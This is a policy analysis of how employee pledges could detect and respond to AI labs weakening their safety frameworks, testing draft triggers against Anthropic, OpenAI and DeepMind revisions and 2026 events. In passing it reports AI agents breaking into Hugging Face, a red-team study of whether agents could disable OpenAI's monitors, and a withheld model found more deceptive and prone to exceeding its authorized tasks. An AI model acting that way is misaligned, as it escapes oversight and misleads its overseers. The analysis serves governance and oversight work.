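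Anyone who can read the two documents can apply this test. An outside reader compared the first two versions of Anthropic's policy in October 2024, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Comparing versions has since become easier, because Anthropic has published a redline for each of the four versions after 3.0.

The test misses changes made outside the sentence it checks. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard through a footnote, so a signer who checked only the main promise would have found it intact. Anthropic's old exception for competitors changed in a similar way. According to GovAI, the company could at first loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0 on, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.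 Version 2.0 kept the commitment to pause but applied it in fewer situations. Anthropic's changelog doesn't list the wider exception among the changes in that version.

If the annex includes goals, the test can also be triggered when the lab achieves one. In April 2026, Anthropic replaced its goal of launching ambitious security research projects because it had launched them, and set more detailed goals for running them. A signer who had listed the original goal would have found it deleted. It is therefore better to leave goals out of the annex.

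### The permission test

A second approach ignores the wording and asks what the company may now do.

> The current framework lets the company do something, or leave something undone, that the signed framework ruled out in the same circumstances.

In the notation used for version clauses, S₀ is the set of acts barred by the signed framework and Sₜ is the set barred by the current one. The permission test fires if any act in S₀ is missing from Sₜ. It catches the footnote, the wider exception, raised thresholds and narrowed scope, wherever they appear in the document.

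The words "in the same circumstances" prevent a defender of version 3.0 from arguing that it allowed nothing new. GovAI points out that the exception for competitors had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, so the defender could otherwise say that the company could already have lowered its safeguards under that exception.

Suppose, though, that Anthropic builds a model that could greatly help a state's weapons program, that ASL-3 protections don't make the risk acceptable, and that every rival is years behind. Under version 2.2, Anthropic couldn't have released the model, because the exception wouldn't have applied. Under version 3.0, it could release the model, because its duties to delay cover only models that automate research. This meets the test, since the two versions give different answers in the same circumstances.

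Rules that list what is allowed are the easiest to compare across versions. Under the May 2025 text of its framework, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model that had passed a threshold only if it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment. A signer can check whether a later version keeps both conditions. But a rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk doesn't clearly bar anything, so nobody can show that a later version allows more.

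On its own, the test would also trigger the pledge far too often, because almost every revision permits something new. In version 3.4, for example, Anthropic allowed itself to publish a Risk Report that describes its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. That change is too minor to justify a walkout. Drafters can limit the test to the commitments in the annex and add the materiality condition they use for breaches.

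Judging whether a revision weakens the framework takes more skill than comparing sentences, and two careful readers may disagree. Signers can make it easier by writing about ten short scenarios when they sign and recording the answer to each under the current framework. One might read, "A model has passed the biological threshold, and a skilled engineer acting alone could steal its weights. May Anthropic release it?" The answer was no under version 2.1, but yes under version 2.2 if the other safeguards were in place. After each revision, a small panel of people who understand both the policy and the technology would answer the questions again. The scenarios won't cover everything, but the lab would find it hard to explain away a changed answer.

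### The procedural test

Signers may not want to judge the content of a revision at all. They can ask how the company made it.

> The company loosens a listed commitment without 30 days' public notice, published reasons, its board's approval, or a published outside review. Any one of these omissions is enough.

Without the last sentence, management could argue that the trigger applies only when all four are missing. At Anthropic that would almost never happen, since the policy already requires board approval and a changelog entry. But if one omission is enough, nearly every loosening there would set off the trigger, because the company doesn't promise advance notice and it arranges outside reviews of its Risk Reports and its compliance, not of amendments. Most groups would do better to keep only the notice and the reasons, which an honest company can easily provide and anyone can easily check.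 Board approval is harder to verify because outsiders usually have to take the company's word for it.

This test is good at catching quiet changes. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Anthropic later removed the promise without recording the removal in the changelog. A signer who missed the deletion at the time would have had no published reasons to examine.

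The test doesn't help against a company that weakens its framework openly. When Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause, it published a long explanation the same day. If Anthropic had also given a month's notice, the revision would have passed the two-part version of the test, even though it removed the promise that many signers would have cared about most. The state laws don't guarantee warning either, because they let a company publish its justification after the change.

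The procedural test has to be limited to revisions that loosen a commitment, because a company that discovers a dangerous gap should be able to close it immediately. Someone then has to decide which revisions those are, so the test depends on one of the other two. It is most useful for deciding how strongly to respond once a weakening has been found.

### Revisions that loosen one rule and tighten another

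Most of the revisions at the three companies were mixed. When S₀ and Sₜ each contain acts that the other lacks, neither framework is stricter overall. Signers can try to weigh the changes against each other, but those who worry about bioweapons will weigh them differently from those who worry about runaway research. A company could also add an easy new rule to every revision so that it always had something to weigh against the rules it weakened.

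It is safer to count a new rule as compensation only if it protects against the same danger as the old one. Under that test, OpenAI's stricter threshold for cyberattacks would not make up for removing persuasion from its framework.

Anthropic's new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is harder to classify. The February 2026 threshold probably covered a model that speeds up the ordinary laboratory work of an expert team building a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but can't replace any of the few specialists such a project needs. The May threshold probably doesn't cover that model, but it does cover one that can replace a specialist in building a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, which the February threshold left out.

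The first model triggers the permission test. Anthropic would reply that scarce expertise is the main barrier to such weapons, so the new threshold better reflects the danger. A panel could reasonably accept the new threshold as an equivalent replacement, but it should at least see evidence that expertise is the main barrier. Otherwise it would be relying only on the company's explanation.

Drafters also have to decide whether disclosure can replace a limit. GovAI counts Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap as partial compensation for the lost commitment to pause, but neither requires the company to stop. Signers who want to prevent dangerous acts shouldn't accept a report in place of a prohibition, and they should write this into the pledge before the lab revises its framework.

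### Changes called clarifications

A company may describe an edit as a clarification, and sometimes it is right. In version 3.1 of its framework, for example, Anthropic stated more clearly that it may pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, without removing any commitment.

Other uses of "clarified" are less convincing. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 lists the removal of its promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation under a heading that begins "Clarified". The company also said it was clarifying an ambiguous testing interval and extending it from three months to six, but the extension was a real change. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* includes an informal estimate that models' effective scale was growing 35-fold a year. At that pace, scale grows about 2.4-fold in three months (35^0.25) and 5.9-fold in six (35^0.5). Anthropic limited the effect by also requiring tests after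 a fourfold increase in effective compute, but a model could still change much more between tests than before.

The hardest cases involve text that really was ambiguous. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that several outside reviewers may each read a different part of a Risk Report, as long as together they cover all of it. The company may always have intended this, but a reader of the earlier text could have expected one reviewer to see the whole report. A reviewer who reads the whole report is more likely to notice that a dangerous ability described in one chapter defeats a safeguard in another.

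A pledge can handle this by having signers judge the change against what a reasonable signer would have understood on the day of signing, whatever the company calls it. Signers can make that easier by attaching a short note on how they read the framework's most important sentences. If two readings were equally natural, and neither the note nor the company's earlier conduct favors the stricter one, the company should get the benefit of the doubt, because signers would otherwise be enforcing a promise it didn't clearly make.

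### Many small steps

Suppose a framework requires filters that let through no more than 1 percent of dangerous requests, and a pledge counts a loosening as material if it more than doubles the current limit. The company raises the limit to 1.8 percent, then 3.2 percent, then 5.8 percent. Each revision multiplies the limit by about 1.8, so none sets off the trigger, but together they allow nearly six times as many dangerous requests through.

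If signers compare each revision with the version they signed, the trigger fires at the second step, when the limit has more than tripled. A weakening trigger therefore has to use the signed version as its baseline.

Company documents mostly record changes one step at a time. Anthropic's changelog describes how each version differs from the one before. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, with separate entries for the two revised thresholds, the reporting dates, redactions and governance. These lists are useful, but an employee who signed two years earlier would have to combine several of them to see everything that had changed. One volunteer should keep a comparison with the signed text and update it after every revision.

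Annual renewal can undo this protection. If signers adopt the latest framework as their baseline each year, the past year's small changes no longer count toward the trigger. Before signers renew, the organizers should show them the whole year's changes in one document and let them keep the old version of any rule as their baseline.

### The case for letting companies revise

A weakening trigger penalizes a company for changing its mind, and frameworks contain plenty of rules worth changing, such as Anthropic's early rules on autonomous replication and three-month testing. If several hundred employees had threatened to act over any loosening, management might have kept both rules to avoid trouble, and safety staff would have gone on spending time on them.

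The trigger can also penalize a company for being honest. GovAI describes three choices for a company that has promised to pause but can't put adequate safeguards in place. It can pause and fall behind. It can keep the promise and use its exception for competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its models add little risk even when they add a lot. Or it can drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the third choice to leaving in place commitments that the company won't follow, but only that choice sets off a weakening trigger.

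Bad rules can also distort a company's judgment of its own models. According to GovAI, one reason for version 3.0 was that declaring a higher threshold crossed would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. Employees who force a company to keep such a rule also preserve its incentive to understate what its models can do.

These are good arguments against a trigger that covers every change, but they are weaker against a narrow one. There are three ways to narrow the trigger.

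#### Core commitments only

Signers can limit the trigger to the few commitments whose loss would change their view of the company, such as a halt on the most dangerous models. Management could then revise testing schedules, definitions and reporting formats without setting off the trigger.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a core rule can also be mistaken. In 2023 a sensible group might well have put autonomous replication on its list. Signers therefore need a way to accept a revision they find convincing. The version clause already lets them remove a rule by a two-thirds vote, and the same vote could cancel the response to a weakening.

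#### Changes made shortly before a threshold

A company that loosens a rule years before it matters is probably correcting a mistake. If it does so just before the rule would have constrained one of its models, signers have more reason to suspect that it made the change because of that model. A timing limit restricts the trigger to these late changes. It also encourages companies to be candid, since a company that expects to drop a commitment can avoid the trigger by saying so early.

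The length of the period can determine whether a revision counts. Anthropic last revised its threshold for automated research on July 8, 2026. On November 10 it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The two dates are 125 days apart, so the revision would have fallen outside a 90-day limit but within a 180-day one. This case shows that three months can be too short, though one case can't show that 180 days is right.

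A longer period can defeat its own purpose. Anthropic revised its policy so often in 2026 that a two-year limit would have covered nearly every edit.

The company also controls when it declares a threshold crossed, so it could wait until the period had run out. Signers can prevent this by counting earlier warnings, such as METR's finding, based on extensive non-public data, that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Those are reasonable minimum terms for an evaluator named in a pledge. But METR published its finding on November 5, 120 days after the revision, so signers relying on it would still have waited until then.

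The wording has to cover expected progress too. As Zinner explains, Anthropic based its November finding on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. The day before, the company had written in the documentation for its newest released model that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A limit that applied only when "a model reaches the threshold" could have left signers arguing about whether any model had.

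A company could also get around the timing limit by removing all its firm commitments well in advance. But if the pledge refers to whichever version of the framework is stricter, acts that the old version barred would still count as breaches.

#### Changes without an equivalent replacement

Drafters can also exempt a change if the new rule protects against the same danger at least as well as the old one. A company could then replace an outdated list of security controls with a better method, a change the textual test would otherwise treat as a deletion.

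Signers should count a replacement safeguard only once the company has written it into the framework itself. Companies often announce new safeguards elsewhere. Amodei wrote in November 2026, for example, that Anthropic had committed to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees, and had begun working with them. This may well be a stronger check than some the company has removed. But while the commitment appears only in an essay and other announcements, Anthropic could end the arrangement without revising its policy or adding an entry to the changelog.

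### Why the response should usually be milder than for a breach

One reason to treat a company more gently for editing a rule than for breaking it is that the company hasn't yet done the dangerous thing and has told people what it is doing.

Suppose management privately concludes that it won't keep a commitment. It can revise the framework openly now, or leave the text unchanged and say nothing. Assume there is a 50 percent chance that the commitment ever applies to a model, and an 80 percent chance that signers could then prove a breach. If their response to a breach would do 100 units of harm to the company, the expected harm from staying quiet is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100, or 40 units. Revising openly is better for the company only if the response to the revision does less than 40 units of harm. If signers would stage the same walkout in either case, the company does better by hiding its intentions.

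The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any others. The harder a breach is to detect, the milder the response to an open revision has to be. A revision should still have consequences for the company, since otherwise management could delete a rule the week before it applied.

With a stricter-of reference, signers lose little by starting gently. They can ask for an explanation when the company deletes a rule, and still stop work if it later does what the rule barred. Starting gently is riskier when the company removes a check. If employees lose access to the reports that would have revealed a dangerous act, they may see the edit but never learn of the act. They therefore have good reason to press harder at once, for example by asking management to restore the access before they work on the next model.

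### A model clause

The clause below combines the permission test with the three limits. In it, the procedural test and the timing limit determine only whether the response can go beyond a public request.

> The company weakens its framework if the current version lets it do something, or leave something undone, that a commitment in the annex ruled out in the same circumstances. Signers compare the current version with the signed one, whatever the company calls the change. A change does not count if the framework contains a new rule that protects against the same danger at least as well, but a duty to publish information does not replace a limit on what the company may do. Within 14 days of learning of a weakening, signers publicly ask the company to reverse or explain it, and the company has 30 days to answer. If the company does not reverse the change, signers vote on whether to stop work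 on the models that the old commitment covered, but only if (a) the company gave less than 30 days' public notice or published no reasons, or (b) the company or the named evaluator announces, before the change or within 180 days after it, that a relevant threshold has been met, or may have been. Stopping work requires a two-thirds majority. The named panel decides from published documents whether a change is a weakening and whether a replacement is adequate.

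The clause has no separate test for changes in wording, because a deleted sentence doesn't matter if another rule still bars the same acts. Volunteers would still search for the annex sentences after each revision, since this is the quickest way to find changes the panel should examine.

The first response is automatic because signers risk little by making it and it gives the company a chance to correct an oversight. An automatic stoppage would be riskier, because nobody can predict in 2026 which rules will look foolish in 2027. A vote lets people read the company's reasons before they risk their jobs, but it also makes the threat less certain, and some drafters will think that drawback too great. Those drafters could reverse the default for one or two commitments they are sure about, so that signers stop work unless two-thirds vote against stopping.

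The stoppage covers only the models that the old commitment covered, which keeps the response in proportion to the change. If Anthropic weakened a rule about models that automate research, signers would refuse to work on those models but could continue their other work, including safety work. Management could end the dispute by restoring that rule.

Under condition (b), a weakening stays open for 180 days. Signers who received a reasonable explanation in July might have to vote in November, after the company announced that it had met the threshold. They would then know how soon the old rule would have applied, which they hadn't known in July.

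## Testing draft triggers against past revisions and two events of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their safety frameworks twelve times between October 2024 and July 2026, and none appears to have published a newer version by early December. Drafters can test a clause against those revisions before asking anyone to sign it, to see how often it would have obliged people to act.

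### Four clauses and twelve revisions

The table covers four clauses. One fires on any change to the framework, and two are the textual and permission tests from the previous section. The last fires only if the permission test is satisfied and the company declares a threshold met within 60 days after the revision.

Each row compares a version with the one before it, so a single deletion counts once. We assume the signers' list covers commitments on stopping, the safeguards for each threshold, testing and outside review. A question mark means a careful panel could have decided the other way.

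| Revision | Date | Any change | Textual test | Permission test | Permission test, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | No? |
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No? |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Yes | No | No? | No |
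| Anthropic 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes? | No |
| Anthropic 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI 2 | April 15, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Yes | No? | No? | No |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Yes | No? | No? | No |
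| **Times fired** | | **12** | **5** | **8** | **0** |

The textual test would have fired four to seven times, the permission test five to eleven times, and the timed clause at most twice. The exact counts depend on how a panel would have settled the doubtful entries.

The doubts have different causes:

- **Anthropic 2.1** dropped the duty to define the next safety level's tests in advance. This counts only if signers had listed that duty, and a group that kept to a few core commitments probably wouldn't have.
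- **Anthropic 3.1** excluded models that double researchers' productivity without doubling progress. The February wording might have covered them, but it was ambiguous, so the company gets the benefit of the doubt.
- **Anthropic 3.3** meets the permission test unless a panel accepts the new threshold for novel weapons as an equivalent replacement.
- **Google DeepMind 2.0** changed "would" to "may" in its promise about pausing, which clearly meets the textual test. The permission test is less clear, because version 1.0 already let the company take extra steps instead of pausing.
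- **Google DeepMind 3.0 and 3.1** mainly added material. A line-by-line comparison could still turn up a loosened rule.

The two doubtful entries in the last column depend on what counts as declaring a threshold met. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, 52 days after version 2.1 and eight days after version 2.2. It did so as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the biological threshold, but it made no finding that the model had. A clause that requires a finding would cover neither revision. If the clause also counts "may have been met", it would cover both, including version 2.1's removal of the duty to have ASL-4 tests ready.

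### False alarms and misses

A clause triggered by any change to the framework would have required Anthropic's employees to act five times between February and July 2026, once because the company had given the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. That one would have been a false alarm, and so, probably, would the other three revisions that don't meet the permission test.

The textual test misses versions 2.2, 3.3 and 3.4 of Anthropic's policy because each changed a footnote or a definition that the listed promises depend on, without changing the promises themselves. The test also fires on some changes that few people would resign over, such as the longer testing interval in version 2.0.

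The timed clause does worst, partly because 60 days is short and partly because the result depends on which date ends the period. Version 3.4 falls well inside the limit if the period ends on July 15, the date by which METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the automated research threshold, but well outside it if the period ends on November 10, when the company declared the threshold met.

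In Version 3.0, Anthropic removed the lower AI research threshold just as its models were getting close to it, so it could never declare that threshold met. This shows a worse flaw in a timing limit that takes effect only when a company declares a threshold met, because the company can escape the limit by deleting the threshold along with the rule.

The permission test is the only one of the four that catches every important loosening without also firing on clear improvements. It would still have fired on six of Anthropic's eight revisions in 21 months. Six public requests for an explanation would be tolerable, but nobody would pledge to walk out six times, which supports a mild automatic response.

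The model clause from the previous section looks less selective when tested on the same history. It allows a vote on stopping work if the company gave less than 30 days' notice. Anthropic doesn't promise notice, so signers could probably have held a vote after each of the six loosenings. The two-thirds majority requirement would have been the only real limit on stopping work. Drafters who want fewer votes could delete the notice condition and keep the one about missing reasons.

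These scores also overstate how well the permission test works, because anyone who writes a clause after studying twelve revisions will fit it to them. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August will be a fairer trial if signers choose their list and record their scenarios before OpenAI publishes the new text.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's Astra was the first model that any of the three companies publicly placed at its top level for cyberattacks, and it reached that level while version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was in force.

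| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 21 | Disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks after the incident |
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller-scale training continued |
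| August 28 | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had held back |
| September 1 | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Began releasing Astra |

The release came 27 days after the first announcement and two days after the designation. It was phased, starting with businesses, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*.

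OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, though the pause looks like a result of the framework. OpenAI says it paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, while it hardened its training infrastructure. It hasn't published the start date, but if the pause began by July 21, it was over by August 4, three days before the announcement about Astra.

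### Whether OpenAI had to halt

Three rules in version 2 could have applied. They require OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, to add safeguards during development when it forecasts a Critical model, and to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard.

OpenAI met the first rule and published its doubts the day after it formed them. It announced isolated testing environments, restrictions on network and tool access, encryption for the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. These controls are at least a serious attempt to meet the second rule.

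The third rule is harder to apply. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework doesn't mention slowing down. OpenAI had to halt development if the rule for Critical models applied on August 7; otherwise, it had to add safeguards but could have kept its pace.

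OpenAI's best defense is that the duty to halt begins with a formal determination. On that reading, the duty began on September 1 and ended immediately, because OpenAI described its safeguards for Critical models in the same announcement as the designation. The large run that restarted on August 28 was also permissible on that reading because no model was yet Critical, even though the run was for future versions of Astra and OpenAI made the designation four days later.

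A critic would count from August 7, since OpenAI took its own doubts seriously enough to pause part of the work. Training continued after that date. OpenAI said the smaller runs were to study the model's behavior and validate its safeguards, which a sensible pledge would allow. The large run is harder to justify as safety work. OpenAI could answer that it had specified new security requirements by then, and it says it restarted the run only after putting them in place.

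Both sides therefore argue about what it means to specify a Critical standard. Version 2 has an appendix that describes the standard for High models, covering security, misuse and misalignment. OpenAI has published no equivalent for Critical models. It has described what it did for Astra, but the next model may need more, and nobody outside the company can tell what minimum that model would have to meet. However, a detailed internal document would satisfy the rule.

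So OpenAI may have complied, but an outsider can't confirm it. That would also have been the position of most of its employees.

### Whether the sample trigger fired

The original sample trigger, "the lab trains past its stated threshold without its stated safeguards", is too ambiguous to use here because OpenAI hadn't stated any safeguards for Critical models when Astra reached the threshold. One signer could say that the company was therefore training without them, and another that the trigger didn't apply because there were no stated safeguards to omit.

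The version rewritten for OpenAI does better. Its 30-day period began on August 7, and OpenAI published its safeguards and finding five days before the period ended, so signers would have had no duty to stop work.

The trigger's wording has a flaw, though. It calls for a finding that the safeguards required *during development* are sufficient, while OpenAI found that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk *for release*. The dangers differ, because a released model may help a criminal, whereas a model in training may break out of its environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The September 1 announcement discusses both dangers, and two days later OpenAI listed protections for internal work, including stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. But OpenAI didn't state separately that these protections were enough,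 so a strict reader could say that the trigger fired on September 6.

Most signers would probably accept the broader announcement, and they shouldn't have to leave their jobs over two words. The trigger would be clearer if it required "a finding that the safeguards used in development are sufficient, whether or not OpenAI has made a separate finding for release."

Choosing a different version wouldn't have settled the matter. A floating reference and one pinned in 2025 both point to version 2. Signers who had pinned the 2023 beta would have had its firmer limit on releases, but that limit depends on ratings OpenAI no longer issues. They would have needed someone else to rate Astra, since its refusals might or might not have lowered its rating to medium. A stricter-of reference that included the beta would have had the same gap.

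### What outsiders know about the monitoring

OpenAI's case for its safeguards rests partly on monitoring, but outsiders have tested only the monitoring system that preceded the changes for Astra. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise that ran from July 21 to August 11. Rein and Kaufman, one from METR and the other from Redwood Research, had access to OpenAI's code, the monitors' prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

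They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI was monitoring and whether an agent could switch off or subvert the monitors. They found several previously unknown weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. That seems inconsistent with its statement in August that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, unless the two accounts refer to different monitoring systems.

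The exercise covered the system as it stood on or before July 21 and left out the changes then in progress. It therefore supports the view that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it can't show whether the monitoring of Astra after August 7 was adequate. The October report does not prove that OpenAI breached its rules for Critical models.

Outsiders still don't know which Astra workloads ran between August 7 and August 28, whether all of them served a safety purpose, or whether the Safety Advisory Group had approved a written standard before the large run restarted. A pledge could have signers first request a summary of the group's recommendation, since the company already gives employees that right.

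### Anthropic's automated research threshold

Anthropic's case came to light in drafts of a document for investors. As Zinner recounts, the company warned in a securities filing on October 26 that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterward. In an amended filing on November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On November 10, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

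Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Signers watching only those pages would have missed the event their pledge depended on, so a trigger based on what a company "announces" should also cover regulatory filings.

The filing doesn't identify the future models behind the determination or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Anthropic says it is still assessing the data and working out the implications.

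#### METR's evidence

Five days before the determination, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. To reach that figure, the team spent 11 weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, along with computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

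The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and they tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other labs' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the messier parts of research.

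A factor of two in METR's sense doesn't automatically meet Anthropic's threshold, because progress must also be twice as fast as it would be now without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so the current pace is about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). This rough calculation understates the effect if AI was already helping in the earlier period, but it shows how a company could accept METR's central estimate and honestly conclude that whether it met the threshold depended on what it expected next.

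Others thought the evidence was already enough. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

#### The August risk report

METR also criticized what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

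Anthropic's public statement accurately described its central estimate. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the July models had not crossed. But someone who read "not yet" would probably not have guessed that the company considered a crossing plausible.

The difference would have mattered to signers, because three reasonable wordings of the trigger give three results. If the trigger requires Anthropic's own determination, it fires on November 10. If a named evaluator only has to call a crossing plausible, it fires on November 5, 113 days after the date of the July models. If the evaluator has to find a crossing more likely than not, METR's review of those models doesn't set it off.

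At least 200 employees were entitled to the full report and could have read the franker passage in August, but they couldn't have told the other signers without breaking confidentiality. Some signers of a large pledge would therefore have known for almost three months that its condition might be met, while the rest relied on the public version.

A panel that works only from published documents would have struggled too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing but can't check the conclusion. Signers who name METR as their evaluator are therefore agreeing to trust its judgment.

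### What version 2.2 and version 3.4 require

Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to prevent theft by state-level attackers. If Anthropic wasn't ready, it had to stop until it was ready, unless the exception for competitors applied.

Version 3.4 has no such condition on training, and it requires a delay only in the two cases that depend on competitors. Anthropic would have struggled in November to show that it was well ahead, since OpenAI, as Ruberry reported, had said in September that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

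The choice of reference therefore decides which argument signers would have had after November 10.

| Reference | Rule at the threshold | Does Anthropic's determination settle whether the threshold is met? | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pinned to 2.2** | At least ASL-4 security, or stop, unless a careless competitor is as far along | No, because the definition has changed | Unclear |
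| **Floating, now 3.4** | Logs, assessments, security research and Risk Reports, with a delay in two cases | Yes | No known breach |
| **Stricter-of** | Both sets of rules | Only for the rules in 3.4 | Unclear, for the same reason as the pinned reference |

The pinned trigger is uncertain because version 2.2 measured acceleration by growth in effective compute, while METR measured performance on tasks, and no simple formula converts one into the other. Version 2.2 compared growth in one year with the growth of two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be a factor of roughly 1,000. Anthropic no longer has any reason to publish the effective compute figure.

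If an evaluator found that the old threshold had been met, signers would then have to decide whether Anthropic's security was good enough and whether the exception for competitors applied. OpenAI's progress might well have triggered that exception. A pledge pinned to version 2.2 would therefore have preserved a real duty to stop, but would not have guaranteed a walkout.

The floating trigger is easy to apply and requires very little of Anthropic. Anthropic could set it off by failing to keep logs or by publishing no further Risk Report, but not simply by training a more capable model. If the pledge instead referred to the stricter of the old and new versions, signers would keep the old duty in force and could also cite the new checks, but they would need to find an evaluator for the old threshold.

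#### The trigger written for Anthropic

Part (c) of the sample trigger for Anthropic, which turns the company's advice to the industry into a red line, was designed for this situation. It requires a report that the company has crossed a threshold, and the November filing is arguably such a report. But Anthropic said it had "met" the threshold on the basis of future models, so a reader could deny that it had "crossed" anything yet. Adding "or expects to cross" to the trigger would prevent that argument. Signers would also need a document that compares the company's safeguards with the recommended standard, and the filing doesn't make that comparison. Anthropic's next Risk Report has to address it where it is relevant, so signers would have been waiting for that report in early December.

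A weakening trigger would have applied sooner, since the model clause would have allowed a vote on version 3.4 on November 10. Version 3.4 is the only one of the twelve revisions with a formal finding on the same threshold within the clause's 180-day limit. Signers could have asked management whether Anthropic would have met the threshold earlier under the April definition, and whether it had skipped any review as a result. Those would have been good questions, but not yet proof that the revision had made a difference.

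### Restraint that no pledge required

Both companies held back models in the autumn of 2026 without any known employee pledge to force them. On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

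The triggers did not cause that decision, and they might not have helped if OpenAI had decided differently. Suppose OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same test results and announced that monitoring made up for them. The sample trigger wouldn't have fired, because signers can't use it to challenge a published finding. Version 2 also has no pass mark for alignment that they could have cited. An independent red line such as "OpenAI releases a model that failed its own alignment standard" would have covered the case, but only if somebody had disclosed the failure.

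Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models on November 30, 20 days after the determination. Version 3.4 allows the company to pause at any time but didn't require this pause. The pause also addresses a different danger from the one behind the threshold. A model that automates research does so inside the company, so a pause on general releases doesn't restrict it. The old promise in version 2.2 applied to training as well.

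If Anthropic ends the pause next month, no breach trigger tied to its policy will fire. Drafters could add the announcement to their list of documents and treat an early end as a breach, but that would penalize the company for volunteering, and it might not announce its next pause. Asking Anthropic to publish its reasons before it resumes releases would demand little of the company and let signers judge those reasons. If Anthropic follows through on Amodei's hope of formalizing its voluntary steps and writes the conditions for a pause into its policy, signers will be able to hold the company to those conditions.
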